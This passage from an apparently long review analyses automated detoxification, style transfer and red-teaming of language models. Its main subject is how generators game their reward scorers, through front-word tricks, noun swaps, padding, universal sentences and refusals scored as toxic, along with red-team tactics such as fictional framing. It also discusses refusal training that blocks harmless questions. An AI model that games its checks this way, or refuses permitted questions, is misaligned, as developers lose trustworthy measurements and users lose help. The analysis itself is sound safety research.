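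Stopping at 0.5 should prevent some of the damage described above. TIDE would not change the wedding sentence, because its score of 0.35 already passes. It would still change a harmless text that Perspective scores at 0.6. One of Saglam and Kalogerias's test sets contains prompts about gender, race and religion, so they could have looked for such effects, but they report only averages over all the prompts in each set. They report no human ratings of the text.

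| Study | How it lowered the score | Human toxicity ratings | Results by group | Results by dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Filtering, steering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuning, filtering, steering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faal and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No | No | No |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Changing the prompt's embeddings | No | No | No |

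### Would a better classifier fix it?

If the bias comes from the classifier, a less biased classifier should reduce it. Welbl and colleagues say that the trade-off may be avoidable. Jigsaw has changed Perspective since 2021, so the figures above may not describe its current biases.

The choice of classifier matters. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a classifier that agreed with human raters more closely than Perspective did in seven of the eight versions they tested. They trained it on the fraction of annotators who called each comment toxic, instead of a single yes-or-no label.

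Faal and colleagues designed their reward classifier to reduce identity bias. They trained it both to detect toxicity and to recognise which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions. They hoped that learning to recognise identities as a separate task would make the model less likely to confuse them with abuse. Of the comments it flagged as toxic, 89% were toxic, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on toxicity alone. It also caught 90% of toxic comments, up from 71%.

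A generator trained on this classifier's scores also became less toxic for every group tested, according to Perspective. Its average highest toxicity score ranged from 0.21 to 0.24 across the groups, compared with 0.46 to 0.53 for the original GPT-2. Perplexity stayed level or fell after prompts about ethnic groups. It rose by 9% after prompts about women, by 4% after prompts about men, and by about a third, from 71 to 95, after prompts about religion.

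These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the bias is gone. Overall accuracy can improve without reducing false alarms on text that mentions minorities, which the paper doesn't report separately. The perplexity figures appear to describe the generator's own output, so they measure how natural that output looks, not how well the generator handles text people wrote about each group. A generator could also score well on a prompt about Muslims by quickly changing the subject.

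A classifier can also be fair at high scores but biased at low ones. According to Welbl and colleagues, Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in Perspective concentrate on higher scores, because moderators typically act on scores of 0.7 to 0.9. A training reward, however, uses the whole scale. If mentioning a religion raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.05 to 0.15, the score is still well below the range moderators typically act on, but the generator gets a higher reward for leaving the religion out.

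The most direct test would be to train one generator on an ordinary classifier and another on a less biased one, then compare how well the two generators predict harmless text about minority groups or written in their dialects. Faal and colleagues built both classifiers but report results for a generator trained on only one.

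## How can similarity scores be gamed?

A generator can also raise its reward by exploiting errors in the similarity score. In polite rewriting, the reward favours staying close to the original sentence, so the generator may change too little. In red-teaming, the reward favours moving away from earlier prompts, so the generator may make changes that don't matter.

### One word at the front

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, trained GPT-2 to turn negative reviews into positive ones and positive reviews into negative ones. As in detoxification, the rewrites had to satisfy a classifier, here one for sentiment rather than toxicity, while staying close to the original. On Yelp reviews, one version of the system passed the sentiment check 95.2% of the time. It had learned to put a strongly emotional word, such as "great", at the front of a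 review and leave the rest almost unchanged. Deleting the first word of every rewrite lowered the pass rate to 58.4%.

The other automatic scores didn't reveal the problem. The trick scored 20.7 BLEU against human rewrites, higher than any of the five earlier systems in the comparison, and its perplexity was within their range.

BLEU is a poor guide to the quality of a rewrite because people change a lot when they rewrite. The human rewrites of the Yelp reviews had a BLEU score of 22.5 against the originals, while the earlier systems' rewrites scored between 29 and 55. An unchanged copy of the review also overlapped more with the human rewrites than any system's output did. A generator trained to maximise overlap would therefore learn to make only the changes needed to pass the classifier.

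On Amazon reviews, one version of the generator made a different small change, replacing other nouns with "game" or "phone". The word "game" occurs 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and only 58 times in the positive ones, and "phone" occurs mostly in positive reviews. The sentiment classifier had apparently learned to treat both nouns as signs of sentiment. The generator changed a review of a beef bolognese that turned out wonderfully in the oven to say that it turned out wonderfully in the game. It wrote "game" 291 times when rewriting 500 positive reviews.

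The noun-swapping version passed the sentiment check 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the corrected system. Swapping one noun lowers similarity only slightly, and the two versions had nearly the same overlap with human rewrites (29.0 and 30.1). A second classifier with a different design also passed the noun-swapping version more often (70.4% compared with 57.6%).

### Embeddings make the trick less profitable

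Liu and colleagues wanted a similarity score that wouldn't penalize necessary changes of wording, so they chose SIM, an embedding model that represents a sentence by the average of the vectors for its words and word pieces. The reward is the cosine between the two sentences' averages, multiplied by a mild penalty for a difference in length.

The published examples let us compare SIM with BLEU on the same edits. Both scores are out of 100 and measure how close the edited text is to the original review.

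| Original | Edit | BLEU | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a first stop in looking for a wedding dress | "great" added at the front | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Same review | "first stop" becomes "best stop" | 64.8 | 81.9 |
| Complaint that a restaurant is cheap with drink refills | "great" added at the front | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Same complaint | "cheap" becomes "great" | 57.2 | 84.9 |

The trick also scores higher than the more natural edit under SIM, but the gaps are both about 13 points, compared with 26 and 36 under BLEU. The natural edit therefore needs less of an advantage on the other scores to score higher overall.

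As expected, a system trained with BLEU as its similarity reward shared more wording with the originals than one trained with SIM (BLEU scores of 59.4 and 52.6). Their SIM scores were practically equal (81.8 and 81.6), so the extra shared wording apparently preserved no extra meaning. The BLEU-trained system also passed the sentiment check slightly less often and used the front-word trick more, although the paper gives no count of the trick.

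Switching to embeddings wasn't enough, because the version that fell to 58.4% had already been trained on SIM. That version lacked a reward for fluency and a second network trained to distinguish its rewrites from real reviews. With both added, the pass rate was 94.2%, and deleting the first word lowered it only to 88.2%.

Liu and colleagues had three people rate how well each of 100 rewrites per system preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. Their final system had the highest average of the three systems compared on every dataset, with 2.04 on Yelp, 2.10 on Amazon and 2.34 on a formality dataset. The next system on Yelp averaged 2.02. Across all the qualities rated, the final system's lead was statistically significant on Amazon and the formality dataset but not on Yelp.

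The human ratings also contradicted the automatic scores. On Amazon, an older system called Tag&Gen passed the sentiment check far more often than Liu and colleagues' system (79.9% against 62.2%), but people rated it slightly lower at changing the sentiment. While choosing the weights for their rewards, the researchers had also found that some settings gave higher automatic scores but worse text, so they read samples before deciding.

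The human ratings support the finished system more than they support SIM itself. Nobody rated the version trained on BLEU, so the study doesn't show whether training on SIM instead of BLEU produced rewrites that readers would prefer.

### Why "not" costs so little

An embedding score can be high even when an edit reverses the meaning. In the table, changing "cheap" to "great" turns a complaint into praise, but the SIM score is still 84.9. Changing "first stop" to "best stop" alters the meaning much less, yet its score is lower, at 81.9.

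Averaging explains much of this. Suppose every word's vector has the same length and is at right angles to all the others. If a sentence has *n* different words and we add one more, the cosine between the old and new averages is

√(*n*/(*n* + 1))

"The meeting was long" has four words, so adding "not" gives a cosine of √(4/5), or about 0.89. Longer sentences score even higher, because one word is a smaller part of the average. The two reviews in the table have 11 and 14 words, so the formula predicts cosines of about 0.96 and 0.97 after adding "great". The measured scores were 0.952 and 0.975. The close match is partly luck, since real word vectors aren't at right angles.

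Liu and colleagues didn't test "not" itself, but the averaging treats it like any other word. The average also ignores word order, so "the waiter thanked the manager" and "the manager thanked the waiter" get a perfect score even though they describe different events.

Models such as Sentence-BERT process the whole sentence before producing an embedding, so "not" can change the representation of the other words. How much it does depends on the model's training. A designer can test this by scoring a few dozen sentences against their negations and against accurate paraphrases, then comparing the two sets of scores.

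This matters for detoxification because reversing the meaning of a rude sentence is an easy way to make it polite. If "our manager ruined this meeting" becomes "our manager rescued this meeting", four of the five words stay the same, and the simple model gives a cosine of 0.80. The new sentence also contains nothing that a toxicity classifier should flag. It would score as well as the honest rewrite in the earlier example, and would pass as a success under a joint score built on such embeddings.

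### A sentence that fits every input

Other similarity metrics, such as BLEURT, are networks trained to predict human judgements of translations. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such metrics might improve their reward further. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) tested automatic metrics by training translation systems on them. The "universal translations" in its title are stock sentences that score well for many different inputs.

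Suppose real translations score between 0.50 and 0.90, depending on how hard the source sentence is, and one stock sentence scores 0.75 for every source. The generator gets a higher score by outputting the stock sentence wherever a real translation would score below 0.75. It therefore stops translating the hardest sentences first, and a test set of easy sentences might not reveal the problem.

In detoxification, the reward rules described earlier would fail against a universal sentence. The bland unrelated sentence had a non-toxicity of 0.99 and lost under multiplication only because its similarity was 0.15. If the scorer had wrongly given it a similarity of 0.85, the product would have been 0.84, above the honest rewrite's 0.72. The bland sentence would also have cleared a pass mark of 0.70.

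### Paying for novelty

As described earlier, Hong and colleagues penalise a red-teaming generator for repeating itself. Their full reward is:

reward = toxicity(*y*) − λ₁ · selfBLEU(*x*) − λ₂ · cosine(*x*) − λ₃ · log π(*x*) − β · KL

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the target model's reply. Self-BLEU compares the prompt's wording with that of earlier prompts, and the cosine compares their meaning. The logarithm gives a small bonus to prompts to which the generator assigns a low probability, which keeps its choices varied. Hong and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1, λ₃ to 0.01 and β to 0.001.

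Suppose a proven prompt draws replies with a toxicity of 0.90, but its self-BLEU is 0.80 and its cosine similarity is 0.70. Ignoring the two small terms, its reward is 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.70 = −0.60. A new prompt with a toxicity of 0.60 and similarities of 0.10 gets 0.40, so the reward strongly favors trying something new. A new prompt with the same low similarities that draws a harmless reply, with a toxicity of 0.02, gets −0.18, which also beats the proven prompt. With these weights, a generator that can't find another way to draw toxic replies earns more by writing new prompts that draw harmless ones than by repeating itself. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning to stop the novelty terms from dominating.

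In their own experiments, the balance between toxicity and variety mostly held. The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. When it had to extend the openings of film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them offensively, its prompts drew about as many toxic replies as those from ordinary reinforcement learning and were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts drew more toxic replies and were more varied. Raising the sampling temperature or the KL penalty gave less variety or fewer toxic replies.

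Hong and colleagues measured variety with self-BLEU and embedding distance, both of which were also in the reward, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from the runs in which they added one reward at a time. Rewarding low self-BLEU alone also increased embedding distance, even though that run hadn't trained on it.

The toxicity results need checking too. Llama 2's developers trained its 7-billion-parameter chat model to avoid toxic replies, but the method found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier rated as toxic. That is about 0.5% of the prompts if the generator wrote 40,000, as in the other instruction experiments. But the four replies shown in the paper's main text look harmless. One explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. Another, at 51%, calls college football an unsafe sport. Some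 of the 196 were therefore false alarms, and a reward for novelty encourages the generator to produce new ones.

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) relies on novelty even more. It first trains a generator to write varied prompts, then runs the best ones through a paraphrasing model and keeps the versions with the highest novelty scores. A second round of training raises the toxicity of the replies. The finished prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.030 (lower means more varied), against 0.232 to 0.466 for four other methods. The replies also had the highest average toxicity on Perspective, at 0.651 against 0.610 for the next method. But paraphrasing can lower self-BLEU without changing what a prompt asks for, so the low figure doesn't establish that the prompts found more faults.

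### Padding

The easiest way to make a prompt look new is to add words unrelated to the request. Suppose a generator writes "what is the best way to boil an egg" twice. The two prompts have a cosine of 1. If the generator adds nine random words to each, all different, the averaging model above gives a cosine of 9/18, or 0.5. The generator has gained half of the maximum novelty by adding text the target model can ignore.

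Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, saw their generator do this at OpenAI. They responded with a length penalty and multiplied it by the other parts of the reward:

reward = success × closeness to an example × diversity × length

The example comes from a list of varied goals, so rewarding prompts for being similar to it keeps them varied. This similarity counts only for the generator's first attempt at a goal, and diversity counts only for later attempts. The total score is the product of its parts, which is meant to keep the generator from neglecting any of them.

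The length factor falls from about 1 for short prompts to about 0.5 for long ones. Beutel and colleagues set this floor because rewards near zero interfere with training, but it also limits the penalty. If padding a short prompt raises the diversity factor from 0.3 to 0.7 and leaves success unchanged, the padded prompt still gets a higher reward, because 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with about 0.3 before padding. They used the same length penalty in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much padding it prevented.

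### New subject, same trick

Padding is easier to notice than a generator that changes the subject of every prompt but keeps the same tactic. "Write a poem about parking" and "write a poem about gardening" have different subjects, but if a chatbot's fault is that it becomes rude in poems, both prompts test the same fault. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in one of their instruction experiments, where the varied prompts sometimes relied on incomplete sentences. The target model tended to continue these sentences instead of treating them as instructions.

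Beutel and colleagues tried to measure tactics separately from goals. They embed the goals in a batch, find the directions those goals occupy in the embedding space, and remove these directions from every prompt's embedding. What remains should reflect style. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding stand for subject and the third for style. The parking poem is at (4, 0, 3) and the gardening poem at (0, 4, 3). Their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36, so they look quite different. Without the two subject numbers, each is (3), and their cosine is 1.

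The generator makes several attempts at each goal, and the diversity factor compares each attempt with the most similar earlier one. Beutel and colleagues tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo, with goals drawn from a collection of prompts people wrote to provoke a chatbot. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Flagged" means that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the result above 0.5, and the last column gives the share that met the assigned goal, according to a language model.

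| Training method | Diversity, whole prompt | Diversity, style only | Flagged (%) | Met the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 | 0 |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 | 1 |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 | 15 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 | 3 |
| Same, with diversity measured on style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 | 3 |

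The novelty reward made the prompts four times as diverse as training on the moderation score alone did, but Beutel and colleagues still describe them as "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their experiment isn't quite a test of the original method, because they compared each prompt only with those from the last ten batches. The results also varied greatly between runs.

Their own method has a similar problem. Allowing several attempts increased both measures of diversity, but the share of prompts that met the assigned goal fell from 15% to 3%. The generator was mostly optimizing for whatever the moderation classifier would flag, whether or not it related to the goal.

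The reward made it easy for the generator to earn a partial score while ignoring the goal. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the main parts of the reward, but inside the success factor they averaged the moderation score and the goal score. A result that the moderation classifier flags with certainty therefore gets half of the maximum success score even if it is unrelated to the goal, whereas multiplying the two scores would have given it zero. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative, but it might have made training harder because the generator would rarely have earned any reward early on.

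In a separate experiment on instructions hidden in web pages and similar material, meeting the goal was the only measure of success, so the generator couldn't neglect it. The methods that used reinforcement learning succeeded 32% to 42% of the time.

### Longer prompts and favourite tactics

Embedding distance can also mislead when nobody is training on it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed up the single-seed experiments described earlier with three full runs in which the target model was learning to refuse successful prompts. Tava again measured variety as a ratio to its level before training.

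Two of the runs first became more varied, with the ratio reaching 1.41 and 1.66 in the first two updates. By the final checks, after 24 updates to the generator, the ratios had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of tasks on which the generator's first prompt succeeded against the original target model had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Part of the measured decline in variety came from longer prompts. In two of the runs, the average prompt roughly doubled in length. Even before training, pairs of long prompts were closer together in the embedding space than pairs of short ones. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the ratios rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This only partly corrects for length, because the group of longest prompts had no upper limit. Random padding makes prompts look more different, while ordinary growth in length can make them look more alike.

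Tava also sorted the successful prompts into seven broad tactics. Presenting a request as hypothetical or fictional accounted for none of the untrained generator's 20 successes but 63% of the successes in the last three updates. The runs differed a great deal. At the end of one run, a single tactic accounted for 79% of successes. In another, the largest share was 32%, and three other tactics each had at least 17%. The diversity ratios of these two runs were almost identical, at 0.64 and 0.62, so a developer looking only at the ratio would have missed the difference.

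The tactic labels are approximate because the embedding model that measured the distances also assigned each prompt to the nearest tactic, and no person checked the labels. Tava looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which can make the reported decline look more certain than it is. Still, the decline appeared in all three runs.

### Do varied prompts find more faults?

A more useful test runs the prompts on models the generator never trained against. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* trained generators against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. It used Llama Guard to judge the results and averaged them over five runs.

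REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without any reward for variety. A GFlowNet instead writes prompts with probability proportional to their reward. The paper's full method adds a second stage, which collects every prompt from the GFlowNet's training that exceeded set thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trains a fresh copy of the original generator to imitate them.

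| Generator | Success on training target (%) | Success on ten other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five examples | 18.3 | 7.7 to 27.3 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 on nine, 90.8 on one |
| PPO with the novelty reward | 0 | 0 on all ten |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 4.5 to 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2 | 22.9 to 77.2 |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on its training target, 98.5%, but it had converged on nearly identical prompts, so that figure is close to the result of repeating one prompt a thousand times. It was almost useless for testing other models. The untrained generator succeeded less than a fifth as often on the training target, but a developer would have learned more about the other models from it.

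The generator with the novelty reward failed in the opposite way. In a test against Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, its prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.85 from one another, compared with 0.68 for the full method. They were more diverse by that measure, but none succeeded, while 62.7% of the full method's prompts did. The same thing happened in the worked example, where harmless novelties earned a higher reward than repetition.

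Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successes against the same Llama model with the same kind of reward. The training setups and the scorers both differed, and Llama Guard may not have flagged replies like the one about becoming a doctor. Training with the novelty reward did produce effective prompts for GPT-2 and Dolly, which had no safety training, but those prompts were less varied than the full method's.

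Success on other models doesn't guarantee variety either. A generator could keep producing one prompt that works on every model, and REINFORCE's prompts had a 90.8% success rate on one of the ten models. To test usefulness more directly, the researchers trained a separate copy of Gemma to refuse each generator's prompts, then tried every generator's prompts on every copy.

The copy trained on the full method's prompts was the most resistant to the other reinforcement learning generators. The copies trained on those generators' prompts remained vulnerable to the full method's prompts, so learning to refuse a narrow set of prompts left many of the target's faults in place. The best-protected copy's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

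## How does the choice of scorer shape the harmful content produced?

A generator is rewarded only for text that its scorer rates as harmful, so changing the scorer can change what the generator writes about. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* tests this most directly, by replacing one toxicity classifier with another while keeping the target model the same.

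### Rewarded for a refusal

The researchers normally used Llama Guard as the scorer when training against Llama 2's chat model. For comparison, they trained another generator with Vidgen and colleagues' RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. This generator learned to write prompts that scored well even though the chat model refused them. The paper prints four of these refusals, which the hate-speech classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.96 and Llama Guard scored between 0.00 and 0.02.

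Three of the prompts asked for help with violence against groups whose names seem to be invented, and the fourth asked for a video about Nazis. Each reply refused and restated the request, much like "I can't help anyone mock the people of Northtown". That sentence puts a hostile verb next to the name of a group. The classifier was trained on standalone texts, where this combination was probably a good sign of abuse. The three refusals that repeated a violent verb scored at least 0.90, while the one about Nazis, which contained no such verb, scored 0.72.

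The high scores may also partly reflect the hostile prompts, since the classifier, by the paper's definition, scores the prompt and the reply together. If so, the generator could have earned its reward almost regardless of what the chat model answered. The paper doesn't report scores for the refusals alone, which would settle this.

The reward made these errors quite profitable. It has one factor for toxicity and another for how natural the prompt is. The toxicity factor is

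R₁ = exp[(1/β) × average of log *p*]

where *p* is the classifier's score for each of five sampled replies. With β at 0.1, R₁ is the typical score raised to the tenth power. If all five replies to a prompt score 0.96, R₁ is about 0.66. At 0.90 it is 0.35, and at Llama Guard's 0.02 it is practically zero. The toxicity threshold for the method's second stage was a score of 0.7. All four published prompts would have qualified if their other replies scored like the printed ones.

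The four refusals are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report what share of the generator's prompts led to refusals. It also gives no such rate for the two other training methods that gamed the same classifier.

The researchers kept the hate-speech classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly. These models seldom refuse because they had no safety training, so the classifier's errors on refusals matter much less. A developer who checked the classifier only on such models could easily have missed those errors.

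### Abuse under one scorer, crime under the other

The paper also includes example prompts from its main experiments. With the hate-speech classifier as scorer, 13 of the 14 examples concern a group defined by ethnicity, religion, sex or sexual orientation. None of the 21 examples produced with Llama Guard do, and most of them are requests for help with drugs, fraud, hacking or similar crimes.

This contrast matches what the two classifiers were trained to detect, but the target models also differed. The hate-speech classifier scored replies from GPT-2 and Dolly, while Llama Guard scored replies from three safety-trained models, which more often refuse to produce open abuse. Llama Guard's hazard list also includes hate, so the list alone can't explain why hate is missing from the 21 prompts.

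A made-up example shows how the scorer and the target model can jointly affect the output. Suppose the hate-speech classifier and Llama Guard both score real abuse of a group at 0.95. The hate-speech classifier scores a refusal to write abuse at 0.90 and anything about crime at 0.05. Llama Guard scores real help with a crime at 0.90 and every refusal at 0.01.

| Target model | Request | Replies that comply (%) | Average score, hate-speech classifier | Average score, Llama Guard |
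|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Abuse of a group | 95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No safety training | Help with a crime | 95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Safety-trained | Abuse of a group | 2 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Safety-trained | Help with a crime | 40 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

With Llama Guard as the scorer and a safety-trained target, the generator would stop trying to elicit abuse because the target almost never produces it. With the hate-speech classifier, the generator would keep trying to elicit abuse whether or not the target was safety-trained, even though the safety-trained target refuses 98% of the time.

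The scorer swap on Llama 2 is a fairer comparison than the 14 and 21 examples because the target stayed the same. The four prompts from the hate-speech run are about violence against groups and about Nazis. The seven from the Llama Guard run are about drugs, a casino theft, a fake transport company and other dubious business plans. This difference supports the idea that the scorer affects the content, but there are only 11 prompts, and the researchers picked the four from the hate-speech run to illustrate a failure.

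Llama Guard also gave some doubtful scores. It gave 0.89 to a cheerful plan for selling canisters of "alcohol oil" at an airport, and 0.98 to an invented news story about a skyscraper in the Grand Canyon, although none of its six categories clearly covers false news. Nobody reports human ratings for these replies, so switching scorers may have replaced one set of errors with a smaller or less obvious one.

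The kinds of abuse a scorer misses also shape the output. When GPT-2 gave reasons why men could not succeed at the United Nations, the hate-speech classifier scored the reply at 0.00, though similar claims about ethnic groups scored 0.71 and 0.99. Vidgen and colleagues' definition of hate includes gender, so the 0.00 looks like a mistake. Such uneven scoring, which is related to the identity bias described earlier, would steer a generator towards abuse of some groups and away from others. A detector trained on the generator's output would then get few examples of the abuse that the scorer missed.

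### Filling in a list of hazards

A scorer with many hazard categories doesn't make a generator cover them all. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against four small chat models. The scorer was Llama Guard 2, which sorts harmful content into 11 categories.

When the target stayed fixed, three existing training methods each produced questions in only one category, judging by the published examples. REINFORCE repeatedly generated questions about how to get into a secure network, and PPO with a novelty reward generated questions about different network weaknesses. Both sets fall under non-violent crimes. The GFlowNet generated several versions of a question about how to find out where someone lives, which falls under privacy.

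Yun and colleagues' own method changes the target during training. Every 1,000 steps, they train the target to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, then reset the generator to its original state. The old prompts then get little reward, so the generator has to produce different ones to score well. They train a final generator on the successful prompts from every round. Against the smallest Qwen chat model, the method's published prompts covered six of the 11 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, specialised advice, privacy, hate and sexual content.

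One of the six is there because the generator asked how doctors treat tetanus and the chat model described the standard antitoxin. The reply counted as a failure because Llama Guard 2 has a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. With other target models, the same category included a question about Spanish law and a request for help keeping strangers off one's own network. Most people looking for dangerous behaviour would not count these exchanges.

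Such prompts can do damage later because developers use them to train refusals. A model that learns to refuse the tetanus question becomes less useful and no safer. Yun and colleagues found that scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed after this training, but none of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless questions.

Some of the labels are imprecise. A question about weaknesses in a metal-detector check was labelled "indiscriminate weapons", a category defined to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. A developer who only checked off categories would count it as a weapons finding.

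To measure coverage, Yun and colleagues calculate the average distance between pairs of prompts, where two prompts in the same category are at distance 0 and two in different categories are at distance 1. For a large sample, this comes to

categorical distance ≈ 1 − Σ *pᵢ*²

where *pᵢ* is the share of prompts in category *i*. If 80% of the prompts are about privacy and 20% about non-violent crime, the result is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. An even spread over six categories gives 0.83. The measure reveals a narrowing that embedding distance can miss, since prompts about different network faults may have quite different embeddings. However, it treats "not toxic" as a twelfth category. A generator that writes half its prompts about privacy and half about nothing harmful scores 0.50, higher than the one that found two kinds of harm.

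The wider coverage did matter for defence. After the Qwen model was trained to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 31% of the new method's prompts still worked on it, averaged over three runs that varied a lot. When the model was trained to refuse the new method's prompts instead, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked.

When Yun and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 2 with another safety classifier, HarmAug-Guard, the published prompts changed noticeably. Three of the six are requests for an insult about someone's nationality or religion, and two of those three are identical. With Llama Guard 2, the only published prompt in the hate category for this target was a yes-or-no question about disliking people of another race. Another of the six HarmAug-Guard prompts concerns suicide, and none are questions about home addresses or medical treatment.

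Again, these are a few selected prompts, and the paper gives no category counts for the HarmAug-Guard run. The average embedding distance between prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.78 in the corresponding run with Llama Guard 2, so the HarmAug-Guard prompts were apparently more alike. The success rate is less informative because it is 87.35% ± 0.15 in both runs, and such an exact match between different scorers may be a copying error.

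### One set of comments, four verdicts

Scorers can differ greatly. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models write thousands of harmful comments for existing Reddit threads, then ran four detectors on the comments. They counted a comment as detected if it scored above 0.2, a more sensitive threshold than the usual 0.5.

| Detector | Synthetic abusive comments detected (%) | Synthetic trolling detected (%) | Real abusive comments detected (%) |
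|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 20.8 | 5.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 43.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 37.2 | 18.3 | 68.4 |
| Perspective | 65.6 | 19.9 | 90.2 |

Perspective scores about 656 of every 1,000 synthetic abusive comments above the threshold, while Llama Guard 2 does so for about eight. A generator rewarded by Llama Guard 2 would therefore get little reward for writing this kind of abuse. The low rate is consistent with Llama Guard 2's hazard list, which covers hate against protected groups but not ordinary rudeness. Of the two Llama Guard versions, the older detects more of the synthetic abuse and the newer detects more of the trolling.

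These figures come from fixed text, so they don't show what a generator would learn from each detector. They also don't show that Perspective is the most accurate of the four, because the table has no harmless comments, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100% in every column.

A low detection rate can mean that detectors miss real harm or that the text isn't harmful. Lee and colleagues tested this for the trolling by having five people judge 100 comments, half of them trolling and half deliberately harmless. On average, their verdicts were correct 89% of the time. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards text that a detector misses, but counts a miss only after an independent judge has confirmed that the text is toxic.

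### When the labels define the harm

ToxiGAN, the adversarial method for producing synthetic training data, takes its harm categories from the dataset it is trained on rather than from a ready-made hazard list. Li and colleagues use a separate small generator for each toxic category and one network that classifies text as one of those categories, neutral or fake. When trained on tweets labelled for racism and sexism, the system has one generator for each. When trained on Discord chats, it has generators for six kinds of expression, including stereotypes, irony and slander. If the labels leave out a harm, no generator is assigned to it and producing it earns no reward.

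The training also pushes text away from neutral sentences, so the choice of those sentences matters too. Li and colleagues repeatedly filter a large pool of real neutral texts, keeping those that the sorting network rates as most clearly neutral, until about 100 remain. A language model then writes similar sentences that serve as the reference points. This selection probably discards harmless texts that mention a minority or contain a swear word, because a classifier rates them as less clearly neutral. If so, merely mentioning a minority would move a generated sentence further from the neutral ones. Li and colleagues don't test for this.

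To see how much each part of the system contributed, the team trained detectors on half of the real data plus synthetic text from different versions of the system. The table gives F1 for hateful text, averaged over four datasets. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how much of the hateful text a detector catches with how much of the text it flags is actually hateful. BERT is a predecessor of RoBERTa.

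| Training data for the detector | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the real data | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| With synthetic text, no neutral sentences | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| With synthetic text, neutral sentences used only to train the sorting network | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| With synthetic text from the full system | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| With real toxic text instead | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Pushing text away from neutral sentences added 1.0 point for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa. Including neutral sentences in the sorting network's training data added slightly more. The full system did about as well as real toxic text, which is a good result for generators this small. These figures are averages of five runs with no spread reported, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

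The detector results are better evidence of useful text than the toxicity scores Li and colleagues also report. Detoxify scored ToxiGAN's output as about as toxic as the training data, or more so. Nobody read the output to confirm this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger or fairer scorer could change the conclusions.

### Narrow text without a reward

Synthetic toxic text can be narrow even when the generator isn't trained on a score. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) asked five language models, modified not to refuse, to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. They then trained a smaller model, BART, to turn the toxic sentences back into neutral ones and tested it on real abusive sentences from ParaDetox.

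BART did worse with every synthetic training set than with human data. Its joint score was 0.481 after training on the human pairs and between 0.428 and 0.459 after training on synthetic versions of the same neutral sentences. When the source sentences were negative film reviews, the score was between 0.322 and 0.362. Much of that larger drop came from similarity, which was 0.634 with human data and no more than 0.559 with the reviews. Film reviews are also a different kind of text from the test sentences.

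Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary of insults, but their counts only partly support this. The human data contained 390 different insults. The synthetic set with the most, which came from film reviews, contained 386, yet the detoxifier trained on it scored only 0.338. The set with the fewest, 293, led to a score of 0.451.

The paper also claims a clear correlation between the number of different insults in the training data and the number that the detoxifier fails to remove. The correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.12 across all 11 training sets. Among the ten synthetic sets it is +0.12, slightly opposite to the claimed direction. With so few sets, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

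Repetition is a more plausible fault. One of the Qwen models used its most common swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 uses of the most common one in the human data. That word made up 56% of the Qwen model's uses of its top five toxic words. The equivalent share was 42% in the human data and 41% for the smaller Llama model, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The Qwen model also swore far more overall, and its top five words appeared nearly twice as often as the top five in the human data. The instructions asked for profanity where possible, which may explain some of the excess.

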